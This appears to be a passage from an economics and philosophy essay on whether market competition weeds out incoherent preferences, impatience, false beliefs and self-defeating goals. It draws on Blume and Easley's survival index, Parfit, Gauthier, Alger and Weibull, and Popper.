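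This could mean that people learned to trade sensibly in the market, or that people who already traded sensibly stayed in it and traded more. Engelmann and Hollard call these explanations the market as teacher and the market as filter. List also brought participants back for four weekly sessions, and the effect shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that at least some of them learned.

Engelmann and Hollard wondered why people take so long to learn such an easy task. They suspected that people were wary of trading itself, perhaps fearing a bad deal or a hidden cost, and so avoided the trades that would have reassured them. To test this, they ran three trading rounds with 74 participants, mostly economics students, in Martinique, using goods such as coffee and rice. Some participants could choose whether to trade. The others had to give up any item they had not traded by the end of the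 round. Afterwards everyone received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper and could swap it in private.

After free trading, 31.9% of participants swapped. After forced trading, 46.3% did, close to the 50% expected with no endowment effect. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.054), and the samples were small. Still, voluntary practice seems to have helped little, since only three of the ten people who had freely traded two or three times swapped at the end. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people learn little from a free market in this setting.

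Engelmann and Hollard's explanation also casts doubt on whether these people had incoherent preferences at all. The psychology of the endowment effect is contested enough that their 2010 paper, *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, uses the more neutral term "exchange asymmetry". Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2007 that the effect depends heavily on how experimenters hand over the goods and describe them. If forced trading mainly taught people that swapping was safe, it corrected a belief without changing their preferences for the stationery.

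### Several ways to mend a cycle

Suppose, though, that an agent does have cyclic preferences, loses money because of them, and decides to become coherent. It still has to choose which preference to give up. Jo, who intended to kill Jay but not to use the cleaver, had the same kind of choice.

Imagine a mine owner who can run her mine in three ways. Method A is the safest for the miners and earns 4% a year, B is riskier and earns 4.5%, and C is the most dangerous and earns 5%. She prefers A to B and B to C, because half a percentage point doesn't seem worth the extra danger. But she prefers C to A, because a whole percentage point is too much to give up. Anyone who controls her permits could pump her just as the dean pumped the academic. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences:

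| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking | How she runs the mine |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Safest method |
| A over B | B, C, A | Middle method |
| B over C | C, A, B | Most dangerous method |

Three other rankings are consistent, but she would have to reverse two preferences to reach them. Each repair in the table stops the money pump completely and saves her the same amount of money. The first is by far the best by a moral standard that gives real weight to the miners' lives, but the threat of exploitation gives her no more reason to choose it than the others. She may drop whichever preference she holds most weakly, or whichever led to the trade that made her notice the problem.

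Other competitive pressures favour some repairs over others, because the methods earn different amounts. If the owner settles on C, the most dangerous method, her wealth grows a percentage point faster each year than it would with A, which compounds into a large lead. Competition therefore favours C, though that could change if accidents were expensive for her, for instance because miners refused to work there or courts made her compensate their families.

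Competition can even favour an incoherent owner over a coherent one with better values. Suppose one owner runs her mine by method C for nearly the whole year but loses 0.3% of her wealth annually by going round the cycle, so her wealth grows at about 4.7% a year. Her neighbour has settled on the safest method and has no such losses, but her wealth grows at only 4%. After a century the incoherent owner is nearly twice as rich.

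## Short-sighted goals

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fall behind if it cares much more about the present than the future. Economists have worked out the size of this handicap and compared it with that of a false belief.

### Is impatience a mistake?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who has the very strange goal of avoiding pain except on future Tuesdays, when he is indifferent to it. This indifference doesn't rest on any false belief. The man knows that a Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit calls his indifference irrational because the day on which pain comes is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit is right, the man's values are mistaken by the standard that some preferences need a reason.

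*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading by the philosopher Sharon Street in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked the operation. His earlier and later selves then work against each other. This could cost him money, as other conflicts between preferences can, but the indifference itself need not.

Ordinary impatience raises the same question in a less bizarre form. Since Plato, many writers have treated it as an error of efficacy, saying that we picture distant pains less vividly or confusedly think of them as less real. Parfit agrees that this is often true but doubts that it explains all impatience. He imagines an experiment in which a volunteer pictures a pain and a pleasure as vividly as possible before learning when either would happen. Told that the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year, the volunteer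 narrowly decides against having both. The experimenters then say they had the dates reversed, and the pleasure would come at once. Parfit thinks the volunteer might well change his mind. Weak imagination could not explain this, because he pictured both experiences before he heard the dates. Parfit is only predicting the result, but most readers will probably recognise the temptation.

Parfit imagines someone called Proximus, who cares more about the near future than the distant future, and who knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret this bias. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. But Parfit points out that people who defend pure self-interest can't use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful when someone else feels it. If they may care about who feels a pain, Proximus can ask why he may not care about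 when it is felt. So Proximus makes no error by his own considered view, and is wrong only by a standard on which every part of a life counts equally.

Many people's impatience is also inconsistent, like that of Laibson's consumer, who changed her mind each day about how much to consume right away. Such reversals happen when people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, but not when they discount at a constant rate. Economists describe a constant rate with a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1, so that a benefit *t* years away counts *β*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same benefit now. A benefit fifty years away counts about 8% as much as the same benefit now if *β* is 0.95, and about 36% as much if *β* is 0.98. The main models of market selection assume constant discounting, which lets economists study impatience separately from incoherence.

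### From profitable firms to accurate traders

Armen Alchian (1950) argued that the economic system selects firms by the profits they actually make, regardless of how they make them. He illustrated this with an extreme model in which firms behave at random, without foresight or motivation. Milton Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that firms that happen to behave like well-informed profit maximisers will expand and others will lose resources, so economists can reasonably assume that firms maximise profits. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) note that Alchian was more careful, requiring firms only to do better than their actual competitors, who might all be doing badly.

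Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to investors in the 1960s. They argued that traders who made better forecasts would grow richer, their forecasts would have more influence on prices, and prices would move closer to the truth. Economists tested this argument in formal models only much later. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and found that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those who do survive.

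In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved more generally that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Traders in these models live forever, and a trader fails to survive if their consumption shrinks towards zero.

### The survival index

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example of how patience and accuracy combine. In it, a coin lands heads or tails each year, and traders can buy one security that pays only on heads and another that pays only on tails. Each trader has logarithmic utility, which means that doubling her consumption is always worth the same amount to her. She therefore invests a fraction *β* of her wealth each year and consumes the rest. She also splits her investment according to her beliefs, so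 if she thinks heads has a 60% chance, she puts 60% of it on heads.

Let *p* be the true chance of heads, and let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> be what traders A and B believe it to be. They face the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare their wealth. Heads multiplies the ratio of B's wealth to A's by *β*<sub>B</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub> / *β*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>A</sub>. Tails multiplies it by *β*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>) / *β*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>). Over many years the share of heads approaches *p*, so the average yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio approaches

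[log *β*<sub>B</sub> + *p* log *q*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)] − [log *β*<sub>A</sub> + *p* log *q*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>)].

Subtracting *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) from both brackets leaves the difference unchanged and turns each bracket into that trader's survival index:

*s* = log *β* − *I*, where *I* = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

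The quantity *I* is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs with respect to the truth. It is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get further from the truth. Her survival index is the logarithm of her discount factor minus *I*. Impatience and error both lower the index, so a trader can make up for one by having less of the other.

Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If only one trader has the highest index, she ends up with almost everything. The proof requires complete markets and upper and lower limits on the economy's total resources, but not logarithmic utility. It also assumes that each extra unit of consumption is worth less to a trader than the last, and that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as her consumption approaches zero.

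Attitudes to risk don't affect which trader survives, because for traders in general the index governs the ratio of their marginal utilities, meaning the value each places on one more unit of consumption. The marginal utility of the trader with the lower index grows without limit relative to the other's. The other trader can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. The marginal utility of the trader with the lower index must therefore become infinitely large, which happens only if her consumption shrinks to nothing. Her attitude to risk may affect how fast it shrinks, but it shrinks to nothing either way.

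### A patient trader with a false belief

Suppose the coin is fair. Trader A knows this but is fairly impatient. Trader B is more patient but thinks heads has a 60% chance.

| | Discount factor | Belief about heads | log *β* | *I* | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Trader B | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

B has the higher index, so B eventually owns almost everything. B's false belief is equivalent to lowering B's discount factor from 0.98 to about 0.96, but A's impatience is a larger handicap. B could put the chance of heads as high as about 62% and still win. As B's wealth grows, prices settle at the levels that would be correct if heads had a 60% chance, so the mistake would not be apparent from prices.

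A third trader with B's patience and A's accuracy would beat them both. Competition therefore penalises false beliefs, but it reliably removes them only among equally patient traders. It also selects directly on one of the traders' values, how much they care about the future, and it can favour patience over a true belief.

B could take a very long time to win. If both traders have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth, the chance that B is ahead is about 69% after 100 years, 89% after 500 and 95% after 1,000. Selection between beliefs can be just as slow. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online economics lecture, considers two equally patient agents, one of whom overestimates the economy's growth by 0.2 percentage points. The accurate agent has only a 76% chance of being ahead after 200 periods, though this rises to almost 99% after 2,000.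 Few people or firms keep the same beliefs and the same patience for that long.

A more patient trader gains wealth faster when traders' beliefs don't differ. If A and B both knew the coin was fair, B, the more patient of the two, would gain on A by about 3.2% every year and be 22 times as rich after a century. The average discount factor, weighted by wealth, would rise from 0.965 to almost 0.979 because B would own a larger share of the wealth, although neither trader would have become more patient. Blume and Easley caution against comparing this process too closely with biological evolution, because nothing in these markets corresponds to genes.

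A trader who learns the truth can still lose by learning it too slowly. Blume and Easley describe equally patient traders who all learn the true odds from experience, and those with more unknown quantities to estimate eventually vanish from the market. This handicap grows much more slowly than the one caused by impatience. With one extra quantity to estimate, a trader with logarithmic utility falls behind roughly in proportion to the square root of time, while a difference in discount factors compounds every year. A slow learner who was slightly more patient would therefore win in the end.

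This doesn't mean the market has treated A badly. A spent more in the early years, as A wanted, and no rearrangement could have made one trader better off without making the other worse off, judged by their own preferences and beliefs. If A, like Proximus, never regrets being impatient, then A's impatience is a competitive handicap but not an error by A's own standard.

### What the traders spend their money on

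These models contain only one good, and what a trader does with it never affects her income. A trader who spends everything on hospitals has the same survival index as one who spends it on torture, if they are equally patient and accurate. This equality follows from the models' assumptions, so it is not evidence that cruel and kind people do equally well in real markets, where the torturer might lose customers or her staff might steal from her.

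A goal's content can still affect the index indirectly, because some goals require early spending. For example, a famine charity and a trust that will build a statue in the year 2500 might both earn 5% a year on their investments. If the charity gives away everything it earns, it stays the same size, while the trust can reinvest and grow to about 130 times its original size in a century. The charity's founders may care just as much about people in 2500 as about people alive now, but they spend now because hungry people cannot wait. The charity's share of wealth would still shrink, as an impatient trader's would. Humans could lose ground to an unaligned AI in the same way, merely because it saved more than they did.

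### Where tastes matter and accurate traders lose

Real markets don't let people bet on everything, which weakens the link between accuracy and survival. Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient traders who buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other thinks it will triple his money. Their tastes lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth and the optimist saves three eighths. They start with equal wealth, but after nine periods she has less than 3% of the total. She could profit from his mistake if she could buy a security that paid out only when the return was low, but this market has no such security.

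The result depends on the savers' tastes. With logarithmic utility, each would save the same fraction of wealth whatever return they expected, so optimism would bring no advantage.

Incomplete markets can help impatient traders survive, as well as traders with false beliefs. In *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) construct an economy in which an impatient trader with false beliefs survives alongside a more patient trader with true ones. The available securities cover so few outcomes that neither trader wants to trade, and each lives off their own income. The impatient trader's false beliefs still affect prices. The example shows only that such a case is possible, since Coury and Sciubba choose her beliefs and discount factor to make it work. But most people live partly off wages that they cannot sell decades in advance, which limits how poor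 their impatience can make them.

Tastes also matter if the economy keeps growing. Blume and Easley show that the index then needs another term. If utility has a standard form in which a number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, growth at rate *g* subtracts *γg* from the index. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, A has a *γ* of 1 and B has a *γ* of 2. A's index becomes −0.071 and B's becomes −0.081, so the accurate trader now wins. B has less reason to save because it expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will be worth less to it. In a growing economy, having a goal that is easily satisfied can therefore be a handicap. A paperclip maximiser that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first would not have this handicap.

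### Selection among fixed rules

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders follow rules for saving and investing, whether or not any preferences would justify those rules. Selection favours the rule that makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest on average. A trader wins if she saves at the highest rate in the market and divides her investments according to the true probabilities, as a patient trader with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility would.

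A simpler bet shows why this attitude to risk does well. Suppose you can bet any part of your wealth on a fair coin toss and get back three times your stake if you win. If you cared only about your average wealth, you would bet everything every time, because each toss multiplies the average by 1.5. But you would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having any money after ten tosses. Betting a quarter of your wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 6% per toss. This is the Kelly rule, which someone with logarithmic utility would follow.

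The reckless gambler has true beliefs and calculates perfectly, yet she goes bankrupt because of what she wants. This is compatible with the result that attitudes to risk don't matter, because that result applies to traders who choose how much to save and would never risk having nothing at all. When rules fix how much people save, their attitude to risk can decide whether they survive. Blume and Easley find that a rational trader can lose to someone whose rule no rational preferences would support.

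Firms can also fail because they serve their owners well. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) model firms with uncertain earnings, whose owners prefer money now to money later. To maximise the value of its payouts, a firm should keep capital up to a certain level and pay out the rest. Its reserves then never grow large enough to protect it from every run of losses, so it is almost certain to go bankrupt eventually.

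Suppose a firm gains $1 million in 60% of years, loses $1 million in the rest, and pays out anything it holds above $3 million. Three bad years in a row will always bankrupt it, and its chance of lasting a century is below 12%. If it started with $3 million and kept all its earnings, it would have about a 70% chance of never going bankrupt. Dutta and Radner show that a firm can pay steady dividends and still have some chance of surviving forever, as long as it pays out less than it earns on average. Such firms can attract investors if the market doesn't demand the highest possible return. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profits. This is nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion, and the profit maximisers fail even though they made no mistake about how to serve their owners.

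Another limit is that the standard models use one number to describe both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) separates these attitudes and finds that people with less accurate beliefs can survive or even take over. An optimist holds more of the risky asset, so she earns more of the reward for bearing risk. She may also save more because she expects high returns. But her wealth fluctuates more, which slows its long-run growth.

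QuantEcon works through a case in which an optimist overestimates the economy's growth by half a percentage point and the other agent is accurate. Both dislike risk to the same degree, and the outcome depends on how strong that dislike is, measured by a number called risk aversion:

- Below about 0.39, either agent may take over, depending on who gets ahead early.
- From there to about 1.47, the accurate agent takes over.
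- From there to about 10.7, both survive.
- Above that, the optimist takes over.

The optimist's belief is the same in each of these cases. Whether her error of efficacy is fatal, harmless or an advantage depends on a taste she shares with her rival.

### When the contest ends early

The survival index describes what happens in the very long run, but some contests end much sooner. In *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, Norman (2020) gives an example in which traders' beliefs affect the outcomes they are trying to predict. One trader thinks outcome 0 has a 60% chance each period, and the other thinks the same of outcome 1. Whichever outcome the market favors actually has a 60% chance. If outcome 0 happens first, the trader who expected it becomes richer, which shifts the market toward his belief and makes it true. He is then likely to win, but his rival would have been more likely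 to win if outcome 1 had happened first.

A contest that ends early can also reward short-sightedness. For example, two villages might be about to fight a single battle this autumn for control of a valley. Each could feed more soldiers by using up its seed corn, but would then go hungry next year. A village that hardly cares about next year will use the corn. A patient village will use it too if it thinks losing the valley would be worse than a year of hunger, and then its patience is no handicap. But if it would rather lose the valley than go hungry, its short-sighted neighbour may win. The neighbour's hunger next year will undo this victory only if the losing village is still strong enough to retake the valley.

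Early reproduction can have a similar advantage. Suppose one kind of organism has two offspring after one year, another has three after two years, and both die after breeding. If all the offspring survive, an early breeder has 1,024 descendants after ten years and a late breeder has 243, because the early breeder's offspring start breeding sooner. But if only half survive to breed, the early breeders just replace themselves, while the late breeders multiply more than sevenfold in ten years.

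## Goals that defeat themselves

An impatient agent falls behind because it spends early, but an agent can also fall behind because pursuing its goal makes the goal harder to achieve. Parfit calls an aim indirectly self-defeating for a person who achieves it less well, on the whole, by trying to achieve it.

Parfit is interested in people who judge their chances correctly and would still do better, by the standard of their own aim, if they wanted something else. This excludes a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often wrong, because he has just misjudged his chances. One of Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer who believes that a good life is a happy one. What she wants most is for her books to be as good as possible. This makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she put her happiness first and cared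 much less about her books, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, and she would be less happy overall.

Parfit denies that such cases refute the view that people should pursue their own interests. Someone who holds that view has good reason to acquire whatever motives would benefit her, even if they sometimes lead her to act against her interests. An agent that could change its own motives could therefore escape a self-defeating goal, but only by coming to want something else.

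### Losing the means or the successors

An aim can also be self-defeating for a group. Parfit calls an aim "directly collectively self-defeating" if each member achieves it less well when everyone pursues it successfully than when nobody does. On an overfished sea, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, whatever the others do, but if they all try, they all do worse.

A self-defeating goal such as greed is often no handicap within a group. A fisherman who holds back leaves fish for his greedier neighbours and falls behind them, and the stock still collapses. Greed becomes a handicap only when the group competes with fishermen from another sea who have looked after their fish.

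Some shared goals do not defeat themselves. If two people both want a particular forest to survive, neither gains by failing to cooperate. But if each wants his own child to be safe, each may protect his child in a way that leaves both children in more danger. Parfit argues that people who all want the best overall outcome can't defeat their aim directly, though they might still achieve it better with other motives. Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that Parfit thinks common-sense morality is the only one of the theories he compares that fails in its own terms.

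A goal can destroy the resources it needs even when nobody else is involved. Suppose a clan owns a lake with 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by 20% a year before the catch. The clan could take 200 tonnes a year forever, but it takes 300 for an annual feast. After six years it has almost no fish left, and by the tenth year a clan that took 200 would have caught more in total. Even a patient clan that cares a great deal about feasts a century from now might do this if it thought a smaller feast worthless. The goal is the handicap if the clan understood the lake and wanted 300 tonnes anyway. If it overestimated how fast fish breed, it made an error of efficacy instead.

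Other goals serve their holders well but leave them without successors. The Shakers, a Christian sect that began in England in 1747 and moved to America in 1774, required celibacy. Arnold Hadd, a Shaker, told Maine Public (2025) that members try to live as Christ did, which includes celibacy and common ownership. The sect peaked in the mid-1800s at an estimated 4,500 members (World Religions and Spirituality Project, *The Shakers Timeline*) to 5,000 (Maine Public). By 1905 no more than 1,000 remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*. The Maine Secretary of State counts three worldwide, including one who joined in 2025, and attributes the decline largely to celibacy.

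The Shakers still grew for decades, because they won converts and adopted children. But a group without children of its own has to recruit every replacement. If 4,500 members stayed an average of thirty years each, the Shakers needed 150 recruits a year to keep their numbers steady, while a church could do without recruits if its families raised enough children in the faith. Celibacy wasn't the only cause of the decline. The sect's leaders also turned people away, and in 1957 three eldresses decided to close the covenant that new members had to sign.

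The Shakers' aim was to live like Christ rather than to have many successors, so celibacy was not a mistake by their own standard. Celibacy can also last. The Catholic Church has recruited celibate priests for centuries, mostly from families that are not celibate. Celibacy is a severe handicap for values that pass from parent to child, but a milder one for values that spread by persuasion.

### Why caring about other things can pay

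Parfit also describes a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers a stranger, the only other person around, a large reward for a lift, payable when they reach his home. But the driver never does anything he expects to be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he was home, paying would bring him nothing, so he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there. A driver who kept promises even at a loss would have got home.

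The driver cannot solve this by deciding to pay, because he knows he will not go through with it. Before the stranger arrives, he needs to become the sort of person who would pay.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment a central subject of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Parfit illustrates Schelling's idea with a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The father expects the robber to kill the whole family whether he opens it or not, since they could identify the robber's car. So he takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to carry on. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to run. The father protects his family by temporarily ceasing to care what happens to it, which works only because the robber can see that he has gone mad.

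In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can work in a similar way. Suppose someone steals a $200 bag, and its owner would lose $300 in wages by going to court to get it back. A calm owner lets the thief keep it, and thieves learn to pick calm owners. A hot-tempered owner goes to court and loses $100 more than if she had let the thief keep it. But if her temper scares off more than a third of the thieves who would otherwise rob her, she loses less overall than the calm owner. Frank thought honest feelings could bring similar benefits, because blushes and other signs of emotion are hard to fake.

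In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the option that benefits him most, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others would offer him deals that they wouldn't offer a cheat.

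Parfit objects that it may be most profitable to look trustworthy and cheat when nobody will find out. The constrained maximiser's advantage therefore depends on how well people can judge each other's intentions.

### A prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. Suppose the payoffs, in units of some useful resource, are as follows.

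| Your choice | You get, if the other cooperates | You get, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, you get more by defecting whatever the other person does, but if you both defect, you get 3 each, when you could have had 5 each if you had both cooperated.

Suppose people in a large population meet in random pairs. A share *c* of them are constrained maximisers, and the rest are self-seekers who always defect. If everyone can tell who is who, constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and defect against self-seekers. They earn 5*c* + 3(1 − *c*) = 3 + 2*c* on average, while self-seekers earn 3. Constrained maximisers earn 4 if they are half the population, and they do better than self-seekers even when they are rare.

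Someone who cooperates with everybody does much worse. If all the cooperators did this, they would earn 2 + 3*c* and the self-seekers would earn 3 + 4*c*, which is always more.

People are rarely so easy to read. Let *q* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and suppose that otherwise they both defect. Let *r* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a self-seeker for one of his own kind. Constrained maximisers then earn 3 + 2*qc* − *r*(1 − *c*), and self-seekers earn 3 + 4*rc*. The constrained maximisers are ahead if

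2*qc* > *r*(1 + 3*c*).

If *q* is 80% and *r* is 20%, constrained maximisers do better than self-seekers once they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that, they meet too few of their own kind to make up for the times they are fooled. If self-seekers learn to fake sincerity well enough to raise *r* to 40%, constrained maximisers do worse however common they are.

Frank also noticed that checking people's sincerity takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check, and cheats do well again. He therefore expected both honest people and cheats to persist.

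### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists have studied the same question for a much wider range of preferences. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences, act on them, and succeed or fail by the results. One might expect individuals who want only material success to do best.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove that when others can see what an agent wants, some degree of departure from pursuing only material success usually helps the agent. This holds in almost every game they consider, and for almost every way in which preferences can depart from material success. An agent who is already making the most profitable choice loses very little by moving slightly away from it, just as someone at the top of a smooth hill loses little height by taking one step. But a rival who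 sees the change will respond, and the agent can gain more from that response than it lost by moving. Whether a little altruism helps and a little spite hurts, or the reverse, depends on the game.

One of their examples, with numbers added, works as follows. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm earns

(30 − its own output − half its rival's output) × its own output.

If both firms want only profit, each produces 12 units and earns 144. Suppose one firm overestimates by 1.5 what each unit will earn, so it produces 12.8 units. Its rival knows about the bias and cuts production to 11.8. The biased firm then earns about 144.6 and the rival about 139.2. If the rival didn't know and stayed at 12, the biased firm would produce 12.75 and earn about 143.4, less than the 144 it would earn without the bias.

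The bias could be a false belief about prices, but an owner who loved output for its own sake could behave in exactly the same way, and selection would favour either. So when rivals can see the bias and respond to it, competition may fail to remove even an error of efficacy that directly affects profit.

In this example, selection settles on a bias of about 1.6. Every firm then earns about 139.6, compared with 144 without the bias, because each firm loses more from its rival's bias than it gains from its own. If each firm's output raised the other's price instead of lowering it, selection would settle on a bias of about 2.7, and earnings would rise from 400 to about 417. When firms can read each other's traits, selection can therefore favour traits that make everyone poorer as well as traits that make everyone richer.

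Heifetz and colleagues find that selection fails to remove the bias in this example even when firms receive only rough signals of each other's preferences, or can't see them at all in some encounters. In some games, players who meet repeatedly can also learn to respond well just by watching each other's actions. The general proof requires choices that vary smoothly, such as how much to produce, so it does not cover a prisoner's dilemma with only two options.

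A more serious limitation is that these models give agents a narrow set of strategies. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that they usually assume agents always play an equilibrium, in which each responds to the other in the way that best satisfies its own preferences. Without this assumption, a mimic can invade any population that behaves wastefully. For example, a mimic among the enthusiastic firms could behave as they do when it met one of them, but agree with fellow mimics to produce less. Mimics would earn as much as the original firms do when facing those firms, and more when facing each other. The paper suggests that mimicry may have a disadvantage, though, since an agent has to learn and carry out a more complicated strategy.

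### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see what an agent wants, pursuing something other than material success leaves it worse off materially, because others can't respond to its goals in a way that helps it. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when goals are hidden and people meet at random, selection favours people who behave as if they wanted only their own material success.

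The words "as if" matter because selection acts on what people do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because she loves honesty will earn as much as one who does it to keep his customers, as long as honesty is the most profitable policy. Her love of honesty becomes a handicap only when she could profit by cheating.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, still assume that people can't see each other's preferences, but not that they meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours or members of the same church, who may have learned their values from the same source. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index, *σ*, which is the difference between a rare type's chance of meeting its own kind and everyone else's chance of meeting that type. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself. If siblings each copy the values of one parent, chosen at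 random, *σ* is 1/2, because any sibling of a child with a rare value has an even chance of having copied the same parent.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a rare cooperator among self-seekers would earn 5*σ* + 2(1 − *σ*), or 2 + 3*σ*, which is more than the self-seekers' 3 if *σ* is above 1/3. She only has to meet other cooperators often enough, and doesn't have to recognise anybody.

Alger and Weibull find that the preference that resists invasion is partly selfish and partly moral. Someone with this preference values an action *x*, when the other person does *y*, at

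(1 − *κ*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × π(*x*, *x*),

where π is her material payoff. The first term is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. The weight *κ* measures how moral she is, and the stable weight equals *σ*. So random meetings favour pure selfishness, and the more often people meet their own kind, the more weight selection puts on doing what would be best if everyone did it. If other people's actions make no difference to her payoff, selfish and moral people behave alike and earn the same.

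In a 2012 version, Alger and Weibull apply the formula to a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. People with the stable preference never cooperate if *σ* is 1/4 or less, and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values they cooperate some of the time. Among the siblings, where *σ* is 1/2, they cooperate in two cases out of three.

It is less clear that selection favours this exact form of morality. An ordinary altruist, who gives some weight to what the other person really gets, often behaves the same way. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (*Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, 2023) find that Alger and Weibull's definition can count the moral type as stable in games where it has no equilibrium behaviour. They try two repairs. Under the first, altruists can invade as soon as the two types behave differently. Under the second, every equilibrium among moral types is also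 an equilibrium among altruists, so the sharp difference between the types disappears. Their criticism does not affect the simpler point that a rare cooperator can do well if she meets enough people like herself.

The content of a goal therefore can't settle whether it is a handicap. Suppose half the population want to cooperate with fellow cooperators, and give people the benefit of the doubt when they can't tell. The other half always defect. With the same payoffs as before, the average earnings are:

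| Can people tell who is who? | Who meets whom? | Cooperators | Self-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Random pairs | 3.5 | 5 |
| No | Own kind half the time, otherwise random | 4.25 | 4 |
| Yes | Random pairs | 4 | 3 |

A cooperator can go from the second row to the first if she moves from a village of like-minded families to a city of strangers. Her goals are the same, but she now earns less than the people who cheat her.

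## Values that damage knowledge or cooperation

How well a cooperator does depends on whom she meets, but some other values may handicap their holders almost anywhere because they make mistakes harder to notice and fix. A ruler who jails critics hears less about failed policies, and one who expels a hated minority also expels its engineers and doctors. If such values reliably lead to false beliefs and bad plans, competition can penalise an error of value through the errors of efficacy it causes.

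### The case for open criticism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper was a philosopher of science who became more widely known for attacking totalitarianism and defending an "open society". He thought political thinkers had long been wrong to focus on who should rule. In The Economist's *From the archives*, he recounts how medieval Europeans answered that God should rule, through His representatives on earth. The English revolutionaries of 1648–49 gave the divine right to the people instead, and Oliver Cromwell soon became a dictator. Neither answer covered what to do when the ruler was wrong.

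Popper's own argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone makes mistakes, including the wisest ruler, and no source of knowledge is free of them.
2. A society should therefore worry less about whom to put in charge than about how to find and remove mistakes.
3. People find mistakes by criticising ideas for their content, and they get rid of bad policies by voting out the governments responsible.
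4. A society that punishes criticism will therefore keep its mistakes for longer.

According to Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, Popper sometimes derived tolerance from the first premise too, arguing that because we all make mistakes, we should forgive each other's and listen to people who disagree with us.

The fourth step assumes that an open society acts on good criticism once it hears it. Criticism also takes time, and a country can still be debating a flood barrier when the flood arrives. The argument is persuasive over a longer period, because a government that never hears about its mistakes can correct them only by luck.

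The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *Book Review*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main steps of his argument. Deutsch holds that, with the right knowledge, people can bring about any change that the laws of nature allow. If no amount of knowledge could bring about some change, that would be a regularity in nature, and so a law forbidding the change. On this view, evils persist because people don't yet know how to end them. Knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, so Deutsch considers it an objective moral truth that nobody should block the means of correcting errors.

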